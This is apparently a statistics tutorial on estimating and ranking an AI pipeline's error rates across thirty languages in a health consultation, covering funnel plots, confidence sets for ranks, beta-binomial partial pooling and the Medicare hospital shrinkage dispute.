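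Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, discuss the same difficulty in rankings of schools and hospitals. They argue that ranks are especially sensitive to sampling variability and that published rankings should show this uncertainty. One method is to simulate many sets of plausible true rates, rank the institutions in each set, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each institution's ranks.

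Readers also compare intervals by eye, and ordinary 95% intervals mislead them. Two estimates with equal standard errors differ significantly if they are more than 2.77 standard errors apart (1.96 × √2), but their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart. Goldstein and Healy proposed shorter intervals, which extend 1.39 standard errors on either side when the standard errors are equal, so that two institutions differ significantly only if their intervals do not overlap. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend these intervals for comparing two particular institutions, as a parent choosing between local schools would. The method assumes roughly normal estimates, so it would not suit S and T.

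Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.22 for three errors among 12 people in S against none among 12 in T, so the audit does not even show that the pipeline is worse in S than in T. Ranking all thirty languages involves 435 such comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for that many, a small language would need ten errors among its 12 participants before the auditors could conclude that the pipeline was worse in that language than in T.

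In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) show how to construct confidence sets for ranks, either for one group or for all groups at once. When they ranked developed countries by school achievement, their conclusions about which countries did best and worst were fairly robust. They also ranked areas of the United States by how well children from poor families do as adults. The confidence sets were small for the fifty most populous commuting zones (areas where people live and work) but much less informative for counties and neighbourhoods.

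A 2022 research brief of the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes what this meant for a programme that helped low-income families in and around Seattle move to neighbourhoods in the top third for upward mobility. Once Mogstad and colleagues accounted for uncertainty, all but two of the area's 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly have been in the top third. A commissioner who sends extra translators to the ten languages with the highest observed error rates could make the same mistake of treating an uncertain ranking as reliable.

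Software such as the R package *csranks* (2024) can calculate these confidence sets. Arawjo's *evalstats* more simply groups results into bands whose members are statistically indistinguishable. Bands are easier to read than thirty overlapping ranges of ranks, and readers are less likely to dwell on whether S is third or eleventh.

### Funnel plots and simultaneous guarantees

A funnel plot shows all the languages together without ranking them. *Funnel plots for institutional comparisons* (Gini and Forni, 2009) describes how the method plots each institution's result against a measure of its precision, with a baseline and control limits that help readers detect outliers. For the consultation, the horizontal axis would show the number of participants audited and the vertical axis the error rate, with the 5% tolerance as the baseline. The control limits are far apart for languages with few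 audited participants and close together for those with many, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

Analysts commonly draw one pair of limits at 95% and another at 99.8%. Exact binomial calculations give the lowest observed rates that would fall on or outside the upper limits:

| Participants audited | 95% limit | 99.8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% (3 errors) | 42% (5 errors) |
| 100 | 11% (11 errors) | 14% (14 errors) |
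| 400 | 7.5% (30 errors) | 9% (36 errors) |

S reaches the 95% limit but is well inside the 99.8% limit. B, with 15 errors among 100 people, is outside both, although its observed rate of 15% is lower than S's. A list ranked by observed rate would put S above B, but the plot correctly shows that the evidence against B is stronger. The 99.8% limit also roughly corrects for the number of languages, since its one-sided false alarm rate of 0.1% is close to the Bonferroni threshold of 0.17%.

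A funnel plot can miss a high error rate when a language has few participants. Seaton, Barker and colleagues (2013) warn in *What is the probability of detecting poorly performing hospitals using funnel plots?* that the probability of identifying a truly poor hospital is likely to be small when few deaths are expected. At a tolerated error rate of 5%, a language with 12 participants has 0.6 expected errors. If its true error rate were 25%, it would reach the 99.8% limit only 16% of the time, so falling inside the funnel is weak evidence that the pipeline works.

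Seaton and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a large hospital falls outside the limits because of a difference too small to matter. A language with 2,000 audited participants and a true rate of 6.5% would fall above the 95% limit about four times in five. Some such differences arise because no adjustment accounts for everything that varies between institutions. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, describes a wider funnel that allows for this, with limits that become nearly parallel as volume increases. In a consultation, differences in recording quality or the share of voice messages could justify using the wider funnel.

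An auditor may also want to compare groups that overlap, such as speakers of S, women who speak S, and everyone over 65. The Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap. Cherian and Candès developed a bootstrap method that accounts for it. The method resamples everyone in the audit many times, records how far the new estimates are from the original ones across all the groups at once, and uses the largest differences to set limits that hold for every group simultaneously. To flag groups, they calculate a p-value for each and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

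They tested the method on COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose rate of being wrongly labelled high-risk was at least five percentage points above the average. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Earlier work had concentrated on differences by race, and testing many overlapping groups revealed the pattern by age.

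The guarantees apply to large samples. In simulations with 100 data points, limits designed to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so only 82% to 84% of the time. Coverage came close to 90% only in the larger samples. But the false discovery rate for the flags was below the intended 10% at every sample size tested.

Estimates for very small groups are so unstable that most of the largest deviations would come from those groups. Cherian and Candès therefore allow much wider limits for groups below a chosen share of the data, which is 1% in their examples. S makes up only 0.2% of the consultation, so with the same threshold its margin would be about 11 times as wide as a standard formula would give, or more than 100 percentage points.

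## Combining languages: tiers and hierarchical models

An audit of 12 people reveals little about language S, but the auditors also have results from 29 other languages. If the pipeline makes errors for about 6% of people in most of those languages, the true rate in S is probably lower than the observed 25%. The auditors can ignore the other languages, merge them with S, or let them partly influence the estimate for S.

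With no pooling, each language keeps its direct estimate. Complete pooling gives several languages one common rate. The auditors found 31 errors among 524 participants in A, M, S and T together, so all four would get a rate of 5.9%. Partial pooling estimates each language's rate from its own data and the other languages' data. It pulls each estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage, and the pull is strongest for languages with little data.

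| Language | Errors | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 400 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| M | 8 of 100 | 8.0% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| S | 3 of 12 | 25.0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| T | 0 of 12 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

In the last column, the rate is assumed to average 6% across languages, and that average gets as much weight as 50 participants. Without pooling, the pipeline looks far worse in S than in T, although the audit could not show that it is worse at all. With complete pooling, it looks equally good in all four languages, which the audit has not shown either. Partial pooling keeps the estimated rate higher in S than in T but reduces the gap from 25 percentage points to about five.

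### Resource tiers in the European Parliament

Reports often use complete pooling to give a single result for a resource tier, a group of languages with similar amounts of text available for training models. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, used tiers to study whether language models represent speakers of different languages equally well. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. The debates date from 2005 and 2006 because the Parliament stopped releasing official translations of its transcripts after that term. Five models summarised each debate in English: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two much smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Each model summarised both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript using four methods, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

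Ordinary measures of summary quality compare a whole summary with a whole debate, which can miss serious errors. In a toy debate about office spending, a faithful summary scored 0.79 on one such measure, BERTScore, and a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72, but a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored each speaker separately. A sixth model, Qwen3, extracted what the summary attributed to each speaker, and BERTScore measured how close the extract was in meaning to the speaker's original words. The swapped opinions then scored 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56. Three people also checked Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

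Model developers rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers sorted languages into four tiers by the number of Wikipedia articles in each language. They used a regression to estimate how a speech's score depended on its language tier, its place in the debate, the summarising method and whether the model had worked from a translation. Every language in a tier received the same estimated effect.

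Speeches in lower-resource languages had lower scores. This penalty remained with the official translations, although Cunningham and colleagues had expected them to remove it. They suggest that the translations may have lost information, because the Parliament's translators often worked through a third, more common language. A speech's place in the debate mattered more than its language, and most models represented speeches in the middle poorly. For those speeches, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 represented everyone so poorly that the researchers could detect no difference between tiers. Both Claude models had a clear penalty for languages other than English. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries improved representation of the middle but, with one exception, did not visibly help speakers of those languages.

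Cunningham and colleagues caution that they had few speeches in the low and very low tiers, and that multilingual embedding models, which turn text into numbers representing its meaning, have inherent limitations. BERTScore uses one of these models to compare the English extract with the original speech. If the model represents a language badly, even a perfect summary of a speech in that language will get a low score. This could also explain why the official translations did not help. The study is therefore good evidence that scores are lower for lower-resource languages, but weaker evidence that the summaries are worse. The results also don't show what share of speakers the summaries misrepresented, because a similarity score is not an error rate.

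### What a tier shows about one language

Suppose the auditors found 14 errors among the 240 participants in the health authority's twenty small languages. The tier's error rate would be 5.8%, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 9.6%. This interval is far narrower than the one for S alone, but it describes the average rate across the tier's participants. The 14 errors could be spread thinly over many languages, or they could be the three errors in S plus 11 in one other language, where the pipeline would have misrepresented nearly everyone.

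A tier's average is a good guide to its languages only if they have similar scores. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one in 101 languages. They sorted the languages into tiers by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The standard deviation of accuracy between languages was about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model, in the top tier of seven languages and 18 to 22 points in the bottom tier of 36.

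Average accuracy in the bottom tier was between 61% and 69%, on a test where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy varied so much within the tier that some languages must have been far from the average. Some of this variation comes from chance, because low-resource languages have smaller test sets, but even with only 50 sentence pairs per language, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 7 points. The tier average is a poor substitute for testing a language in the bottom tier, though in the top tier it is nearly as informative as a test of the language itself.

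Some tiers contain very few languages. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tested two models in nine languages, and their low tier contains only Urdu and Yoruba. On a four-option multiple-choice reading test, LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 81% in the high tier, 69% in the middle tier and 45% in the low tier. If the two low-tier languages had equal numbers of questions, the 45% could reflect scores of about 45% in both, or 65% in one and 25%, the score expected from guessing, in the other.

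Mitra and Agrawal also developed a method that adds reasoning in English for difficult cases. It raised low-tier accuracy on the reading test by 25 points for LLaMA and 38 for a second model, Qwen3 4B. In the abstract, they describe these as gains on low-resource languages, although they acknowledge in the limitations section that the tier has only two members. A reader who expected similar gains for Tigrinya would have to assume that it behaves like Urdu and Yoruba, which belong to different language families and use different scripts.

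A report that uses tiers should list the languages in each tier and the number of participants per language. It should also explain how the auditors set the tier boundaries, because a language's tier may depend on whether they measured Wikipedia articles, web text or a particular model's training data.

### Weighting by participants or by languages

An average over several languages can weight every participant equally or every language equally. For A, M, S and T, the participant-weighted average is 5.9%, as above, which estimates how often the pipeline misrepresents a typical participant. The language-weighted average is (5 + 8 + 25 + 0) ÷ 4, or 9.5%, which estimates how often the pipeline misrepresents participants in a typical language.

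The two averages can differ widely in the full consultation. In the earlier example, where the pipeline got every record wrong in the twenty small languages, the participant-weighted average was 8.8%, but the language-weighted average would be 68%. A complete failure in S alone would add 3.3 points to the language-weighted average and 0.2 to the participant-weighted one.

The drawback of language weighting is that it gives the least reliable estimates as much influence as the most reliable ones. Suppose the true rate is 5% in every language, and the auditors check 12 people in each small language and at least 100 in each larger one. The language-weighted average for all thirty languages then has a standard error of just under 1 percentage point, and at least 94% of its variance comes from the small languages.

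Chen and Jumelet give each language equal weight and estimate a standard error of at most 0.5 points for their averages across 101 languages. This standard error accounts for the limited number of test sentences but treats the choice of languages as fixed. For conclusions about tiers, they also resample the languages to show how the result might change with other languages of the same kind. The resulting intervals can be very wide. For example, they compare the share of above-chance accuracy that Gemma 3 models lose after instruction tuning. In the bottom tier, the largest model loses 8.6 points more than the next largest, with an interval from −5.4 to +27.3.

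The same choice arises in the health authority's report. An interval for the average of its twenty small languages only has to account for variation in which speakers took part. If the authority wants to predict how the pipeline would handle a new small language, the interval must also account for differences between languages.

### Building the beta-binomial model

Partial pooling requires a model of how error rates vary between languages. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the beta-binomial model, which is hierarchical because it has one level for participants and another for languages.

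The lower level describes participants within a language. If the language's true error rate is p, the probability of finding x errors among n people is:

(number of ways to choose x people from n) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The upper level describes the languages. The model treats their true rates as draws from a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to:

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The mean of this distribution is α ÷ (α + β). The sum α + β, here called k, measures how closely the rates cluster around the mean. If the mean is 6% and k is 50, α is 3 and β is 47. This distribution is the prior for each language in the audit.

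To get the posterior for a language, the auditor multiplies the two expressions. The powers of p add up, and so do the powers of 1 − p, so the result is another beta distribution:

posterior = Beta(x + α, n − x + β)

posterior mean = (x + α) ÷ (n + k)

The prior has the same effect as 50 additional participants, three of whom had errors. The estimate is (3 + 3) ÷ (12 + 50), or 9.7%, for S; (0 + 3) ÷ 62, or 4.8%, for T; and (20 + 3) ÷ 450, or 5.1%, for A. The Jeffreys interval described earlier uses the same calculation with α and β both set to ½, so its prior is equivalent to only one additional participant.

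The formula is also a weighted average of the direct estimate and the prior mean, in which the direct estimate has a weight of n ÷ (n + k):

| Language | Weight on its own data | Partial pooling estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 5.1% | 3.3–7.3% |
| M | 67% | 7.3% | 3.7–12.0% |
| S | 19% | 9.7% | 3.7–18.1% |
| T | 19% | 4.8% | 1.0–11.3% |

The prior makes the interval for S about a third as wide as its Wilson interval. Under this prior, only about one language in 9,000 has a true error rate above 25%, so most of the errors in S are treated as bad luck. If S is an exception, this assumption is wrong and the narrow interval is misleading.

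The case for accepting that risk is that shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. If true rates vary between languages as this prior assumes, the typical (root mean square) error of each method is:

| Participants audited | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.8 points | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 3.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 400 | 1.2 points | 3.3 points | 1.1 points |

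With 12 participants, an auditor who ignored the language's own data and always reported 6% would be about twice as accurate as one who reported the direct estimate. Partial pooling is only slightly more accurate than always reporting 6%. It has a clearer advantage at 100 participants, where both the language's own data and the 6% figure are useful, and makes almost no difference at 400.

### How much to shrink

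So far the prior's strength of 50 has been an assumption. The auditors can instead estimate it from the spread of observed rates between languages. If the rates differ by no more than chance would produce, the languages are probably similar and the prior should be strong. If they differ by much more, it should be weak. When every language has n participants and the average rate is μ, the expected spread is:

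variance of observed rates = μ(1 − μ) ÷ n × [1 + (n − 1) ÷ (k + 1)]

The term in brackets is the design effect used earlier for several statements from one person. Here the clusters are languages, and the intraclass correlation is 1 ÷ (k + 1). If the term equals 1, chance alone accounts for the spread.

Suppose the 14 errors in the twenty small languages include three in S, two in each of two other languages and one in each of seven more, with none in the remaining ten. The average error rate is 5.8%. Chance alone would give the languages' error rates a variance of 0.0046. The observed variance is 0.0052, or 1.13 times as large, and solving for k gives 81.

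This estimate can change greatly when a single error moves from one language to another. The second row below shows the same data, and each row differs from the one above it only by one such move.

| Languages with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors | Estimated strength (k) | Estimate for S | Estimate for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 1, 1 | no limit | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 10, 7, 2, 1 | 81 | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| 11, 5, 3, 1 | 36 | 10.6% | 4.4% |
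| 12, 3, 4, 1 | 23 | 12.4% | 3.8% |

The estimate for S more than doubles from the first row to the last, even though the findings for S are the same in every row. This happens because most languages have no errors or only one, so a few errors determine the whole estimate of the spread in rates. Having fewer languages makes this worse, since four languages would provide only four rates for estimating the spread. In the first row, the observed spread is slightly smaller than chance would produce on average, so the formula gives complete pooling. The languages' true rates may still differ, but the differences can't be detected from these data.

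An auditor could give k its own prior and average over the plausible values instead of choosing one. The interval for S would then include some of the uncertainty about k, though with so few errors the prior for k would also influence the result. A simpler option is to report the estimate for S under several values of k, such as those in the table.

Larger languages give better information about the spread because their rates contain less chance variation, but they may not vary in the same way as the small ones. Chen and Jumelet found far greater differences among low-resource languages than among high-resource ones, so an auditor who estimated k mainly from languages like A and M could shrink S and T too much. A separate k for the small languages may be better, even though that estimate will be rough.

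The prior mean also has to be chosen carefully, because a participant-weighted mean mostly reflects the largest languages, while a language-weighted one gives S and T too much influence. One common method weights each language by the inverse of its total variance (sampling variance plus between-language variance). With the between-language variance implied by a k of 50, A gets 46% of the weight, M gets 34%, and S and T get 10% each. The mean is then 7.5%, between the participant-weighted 5.9% and the language-weighted 9.5%, and the estimate for S rises from 9.7% to 10.9%.

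### James-Stein, Fay-Herriot and predictors

Partial pooling is much older than language models. In 1961, James and Stein showed that separate averages are not the best way to estimate three or more means at once, if the data are normally distributed. Shrinking them towards a common value gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. A later version for groups of unequal size, based on work by Bock in 1975, estimates each group's rate as:

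average + [1 − (G − 3) × σ² ÷ Σ n(rate − average)²] × (rate − average)

G is the number of groups, σ² is the variance of a single participant's outcome, and Σ is a sum over all groups. If the bracketed term is negative, it is set to zero. For the data in the second row of the table above, the term is 0.22, so the estimates are 10.0% for S and 4.6% for T. These are close to the beta-binomial results of 9.7% and 4.8%, although this method doesn't assume a beta distribution.

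The bracket is the same for every group, so this version would shrink the rates in A and S by the same proportion if both were included. The beta-binomial model accounts for the difference in sample size. The original James-Stein result also concerns the total error over all groups, so the estimate for one language can still be worse than its direct estimate.

Fay and Herriot extended the idea in 1979, when the US Census Bureau needed income estimates for places with fewer than 1,000 people. They used a regression to predict each place's income from other information, then combined the prediction with the place's own sample. On average, their estimates were more accurate than either the samples alone or county averages, which are a form of complete pooling.

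An auditor can add predictors to the beta-binomial model in the same way, by letting the prior mean differ between languages:

log(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = intercept + effect of resource level + effect of script

The logarithm keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose errors average 4% in languages with plenty of training text and 12% in languages with little, and that S and T are both in the second group. If the prior still counts as much as 50 participants, the estimate for S becomes (3 + 6) ÷ 62, or 14.5%, and the estimate for T becomes 9.7%. These may well be better estimates than before, but a speaker of T could reasonably object that the auditors reported 9.7% after finding no errors. The report would have to explain that most of the estimate comes from other languages with little training text.

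The choice of predictor can also matter a great deal. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts, and Mitra and Agrawal put Hindi in their high tier and Urdu in their low one. A model with resource level as its only predictor would pull the estimate for Urdu towards the one for Yoruba. For voice messages, Hindi might be a much better guide. With thirty languages and few errors, the data could support only one or two predictors, so the auditors should choose them before they see the results. A predictor that applies to a single language, such as a script that only S uses, doesn't help because the model has no other languages from which to learn its effect.

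### Tests of partial pooling on AI systems

Three papers developed these methods for evaluating AI systems, and each of the later two compared its method with earlier ones. They drew small samples from large datasets and compared the resulting estimates with each group's performance on the full data, which stood in for its true performance.

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that give patients a risk score. Its method models how the scores vary with patients' characteristics, then uses the model to calculate performance for each group. The paper simulates six systems that predict heart disease, each with scores for five million people, and draws samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. It also treats 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes as a full population and draws ten samples of 5,000 patients.

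In all six simulations, at least one version of the method was more accurate than direct estimates, and small groups benefited most. But a model that was too simple could do worse than no pooling. When performance depended on combinations of characteristics, such as race and age, a version that left out those combinations had much larger errors in one of the three measures. The confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts data held back from it, and using direct estimates where it predicts poorly. With only 12 participants in a language, there would be little data to hold back.

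*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested that method against several others on the same diabetes records. The researchers drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Eight groups had fewer than ten people, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Their own method, structured regression, predicts each group's performance from its characteristics and penalises large effects. With no penalty it reproduces the direct estimates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same estimate. They chose the penalty by testing how well the model predicted held-out data at different settings.

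Structured regression, a James-Stein estimator and a hierarchical model with normal distributions were all substantially more accurate than direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. They also did better than the method of Miller and colleagues. The three differed little, so an auditor could reasonably choose the easiest to explain. However, structured regression narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 20% while keeping their coverage close to the stated level. A 20% reduction would leave the Wilson interval for S about 35 percentage points wide. The much greater narrowing in the beta-binomial example depends on the prior being right.

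Herlihy and colleagues also detected no differences between groups in the share of readmitted patients that the system had failed to flag. They attribute this to small samples and do not treat it as evidence of equal performance. An auditor who estimates zero spread between languages should be equally cautious.

Herlihy and colleagues' second test was closer to a voice consultation. It used 4,282 recordings from 105 Black and white speakers, transcribed by five commercial systems. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. When they averaged the recordings for each speaker, the evidence for this combined effect disappeared, the intervals widened and the method shrank the estimates more. Treating statements as separate participants would therefore cause a second problem in a partial pooling model, which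 would give the 96 statements from S far more weight than 12 people can justify and shrink the estimate too little.

In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) considered several clients who each evaluate the same AI system on their own data. The method shrinks each group's result towards what the group's characteristics predict, and it can also use results from other clients. It needs only each group's average, size and an estimate of the variance, so clients do not have to share individual records. It sets the amount of shrinkage by estimating the method's error from the sample itself, so no data has to be held back.

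With one client's data, SureMap was clearly more accurate than the other methods on diabetes records and on census records classified by a language model. On English speech recordings, it did about as well as a James-Stein estimator. Complete pooling was best on these recordings when data were extremely scarce, but lost its advantage with even modestly more data. This agrees with the calculation above for 12 participants, where complete pooling was nearly as accurate as partial pooling.

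The gains were larger when Khodak and colleagues combined data from several clients. They trained a model on census data from California and evaluated it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico, treating each as a client. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's error was about half that of direct estimates in a typical state, and it was lower in all but two of the fifty. In both multi-client datasets, SureMap needed results from only one other client to beat the single-client methods.

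The health authority could use this approach if other bodies had audited the same pipeline. Five other consultations, each with a dozen speakers of S, would provide evidence about S itself, which is more relevant than evidence about A or M. Their topics and speakers would differ, so the authority should still give its own participants more weight than theirs.

None of these tests used languages as the groups. In the census tests and two of the diabetes tests, each group shared its age, sex or race with several others, so the models had plenty of overlap to learn from. Languages may have less in common. The tests also needed groups that were small in the sample but large enough in the full data to have a reliable true value, and Khodak and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 40 records. A language that is rare in every dataset may behave differently. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage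 biases estimates towards smaller disparities, which could make a system look fairer than it is, and advise evaluators to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

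## Whether pooling hides or reveals a failing language

Partial pooling lowers the estimated error rate for S from 25% to 9.7%. If S is an ordinary language whose speakers had bad luck, the lower figure is the better estimate. If the pipeline really does fail in S, pooling has discounted most of the evidence of that failure, and an authority that sees only the 9.7% may close the telephone line. The results from 12 participants can't show which is true, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

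### The argument for shrinkage

The argument for reporting the shrunken estimate has three premises:

1. The auditors want the lowest average error over all languages.
2. The languages are exchangeable once the model includes known predictors, such as the amount of training text.
3. Overstating an error rate costs as much as understating it by the same amount.

Keeping average error low is a reasonable aim for a table of thirty rates, but it can conflict with finding a failure. If nineteen of the twenty small languages have a true rate of 6% and one has a rate of 25%, the prior used earlier (a mean of 6%, worth 50 participants) gives a typical error of 3.7 percentage points over the twenty estimates, compared with 7.2 for direct estimates. For the failing language alone, the prior raises the typical error from 12.5 points to 15.5. Its estimate is always too low, since even if the pipeline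 misrepresented all 12 speakers, the estimate would be (12 + 3) ÷ 62, or 24.2%.

*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) points out that shrinkage towards the wrong target can make estimates much worse. James and Stein's result is sometimes taken to mean that shrinkage can do no harm, but the paper calls this an illusion because the result covers a very special situation.

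How errors are averaged across languages also matters. Khodak and colleagues designed SureMap to minimise squared error weighted by group size, but they judged its accuracy with every group weighted equally. With size weighting, an error in the estimate for S counts only 3% as much as an equal error in the estimate for A (12 ÷ 400). An authority that decides separately for each language whether to pay for translators has little reason to use that weighting.

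### When sample size carries information

Languages are exchangeable if, before the audit, the auditor has no reason to expect a higher error rate in one than in another. Their true rates may differ, but swapping the languages' names would not change her predictions. Few people would accept this assumption for Portuguese and Tigrinya. It is more plausible when the model includes predictors, because then only languages with the same predictor values need to be exchangeable.

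The premise fails if the pipeline handles languages with few participants worst and the model doesn't account for this. The number of participants then helps predict the error rate, which statisticians call informative sample size. If the true rate were 12% in every small language, a prior centred on 6% would give them an average estimate of 7.2%. Nearly all twenty estimates would be too low, whereas ordinary chance errors would make some too high and others too low. Because shrinkage is strongest in languages with few participants, it would lower the estimates most in the languages with the highest error rates.

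Sample size can become informative in at least two ways. A language with little training text may also have few speakers in the region, or few who answer online consultations. The pipeline can also drive participants away, as it did with the speakers of T who abandoned the form, so a worse pipeline leaves fewer people to audit.

### The dispute over hospital ratings

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, ran into this problem when it published death rates on a website called Hospital Compare. The site gave each hospital's rate of death within 30 days of a heart attack, which was about 15% nationally. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so Medicare used a hierarchical model:

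log-odds of death = hospital effect + effects of the patient's risk factors

The hospital effects all came from one normal distribution, whatever the hospital's size. The model therefore pulled small hospitals strongly towards the national average.

There was good reason to think small hospitals were worse than average. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) studied 734,972 heart attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals and found lower mortality at hospitals that treated more patients. They found the same pattern for heart failure and pneumonia. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the Medicare model on 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that it significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals. Adding each hospital's number of heart attack patients to the model significantly improved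 its predictions.

George and colleagues later ran a stricter test. They fitted the models to two years of Medicare records and checked the predictions against the next six months at 747 hospitals that had treated no more than 23 heart attack patients in three years. These hospitals had only 1,302 patients in the six months, fewer than two each on average, so no single hospital's results could have shown that the model was wrong. They matched each of these patients with five similar patients at large hospitals and compared the groups.

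| | Deaths at small hospitals | Deaths among matched patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by the Medicare-style model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with patient volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The Medicare-style model predicted about 301 deaths at the small hospitals, but 369 patients died. The model attributed nearly all of the difference between small and large hospitals to sicker patients, but matching showed that this was wrong. George and colleagues conclude that the finding of average risk at small hospitals was a mistake.

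The defence of the official method starts from the question Medicare has to answer. George and colleagues, citing the statisticians' report described below, say that the agency must compare each hospital's mortality with what would be predicted "at the national level" for the kinds of patients it treats. This might seem to rule out taking hospital size into account, because a small hospital with a high death rate should not look acceptable merely because other small hospitals have high death rates too.

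But size can enter the calculation in two places. The published figure was:

published rate = (predicted rate at this hospital ÷ expected rate at a typical hospital) × national rate

Adding volume to the predicted rate changes the target towards which the model shrinks a hospital's estimate. It doesn't define an acceptable rate, and each hospital is still compared with a typical one. Adding volume to the expected rate would compare small hospitals with one another, so their shared disadvantage would disappear from the published figures. The defence is a good objection to changing the expected rate, but not to changing the predicted rate, which is what Silber and colleagues tested.

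In 2011, the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies formed a panel to review Medicare's approach, under a subcontract from a Yale centre that worked for the agency. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' announcement, the goal was still to assess how a hospital's patients fared relative to care that "matched the national norm". The panel's report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), recommended that developers consider different shrinkage targets to deal with the problem at low-volume hospitals. One panel member went further in an abstract for the American Public Health Association, arguing that the expected rate should also reflect hospital size, so that good small hospitals would have a better chance of recognition.

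The distinction between target and standard applies to languages too. An auditor can use a resource tier to estimate the error rate in S, but the pipeline's poor performance in similar languages does not justify the authority accepting a higher rate in S. The authority's 5% tolerance should be the same for every tier.

### Where the hospital parallel breaks down

A pipeline does not get better at S because more speakers of S answer a consultation, whereas a hospital may get better at treating heart attacks with practice, although George and colleagues do not claim that volume causes lower mortality. The number of participants is only a proxy for things that affect the pipeline, especially the amount of training text, and it can be a poor one. For example, a region might have only a dozen Norwegian speakers, but Norwegian has far more text available than many languages with more speakers there.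 An auditor should therefore use the amount of training text as the predictor and check whether adding the number of participants improves the prediction.

The consultation also has much less data on its small groups. It has 240 people in twenty small languages, compared with 1,302 patients at 747 small hospitals in the validation data alone. The auditors would probably notice if errors averaged 12% in the small languages and 5% in the large ones, but a difference between 8% and 5% could easily be due to chance. Fidelity errors are also harder to establish than deaths, which are rarely in dispute, because they depend on a reader's judgement, and that judgement may be least reliable in the same small languages.

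The consequences also differ. A patient who hears general advice about small hospitals may be able to choose a larger one, but a speaker of S can't answer in a language she doesn't speak. The authority has to make the decision for her, so it must know whether S itself needs a translator.

### Three priors for the same 12 people

Suppose the authority would replace the pipeline with human translators if the pipeline's true error rate in S were above 15%. With 3 errors among 12 people, the probability that the rate is above 15% depends on whether the auditor uses the uniform prior, the prior used above (here called the all-language prior), or a tier prior. The tier prior has a mean of 15% and as much weight as data from 20 participants. An auditor might use such a prior if other audits had found an average error rate of 15% in languages with as little training text as S.

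These priors are the beta distributions Beta(1, 1), Beta(3, 17) and Beta(3, 47). Adding the three errors and nine correct records gives posteriors of Beta(4, 10), Beta(6, 26) and Beta(6, 56). When a and b are whole numbers, a spreadsheet's binomial function gives the answer:

probability that a Beta(a, b) rate exceeds 15% = probability of at most a − 1 errors among a + b − 1 people, if the true rate is 15%

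For the uniform prior, this is the probability of at most 3 errors among 13 people, or 88%.

| Prior | Estimate for S | 95% credible interval | Probability above 15%, before the audit | Probability above 15%, after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.6% | 9.1–53.8% | 85% | 88% |
| Tier | 18.8% | 7.5–33.7% | 44% | 68% |
| All-language | 9.7% | 3.7–18.1% | 1.6% | 9% |

The audit results are the same in all three rows, but an authority that hired translators whenever failure was more likely than not would hire them under the uniform and tier priors and not under the all-language prior. Under the all-language prior, the auditors would need to find about 12 errors among 48 speakers to bring the probability of failure to roughly 50%. That is the same error rate they observed, but in four times as many people.

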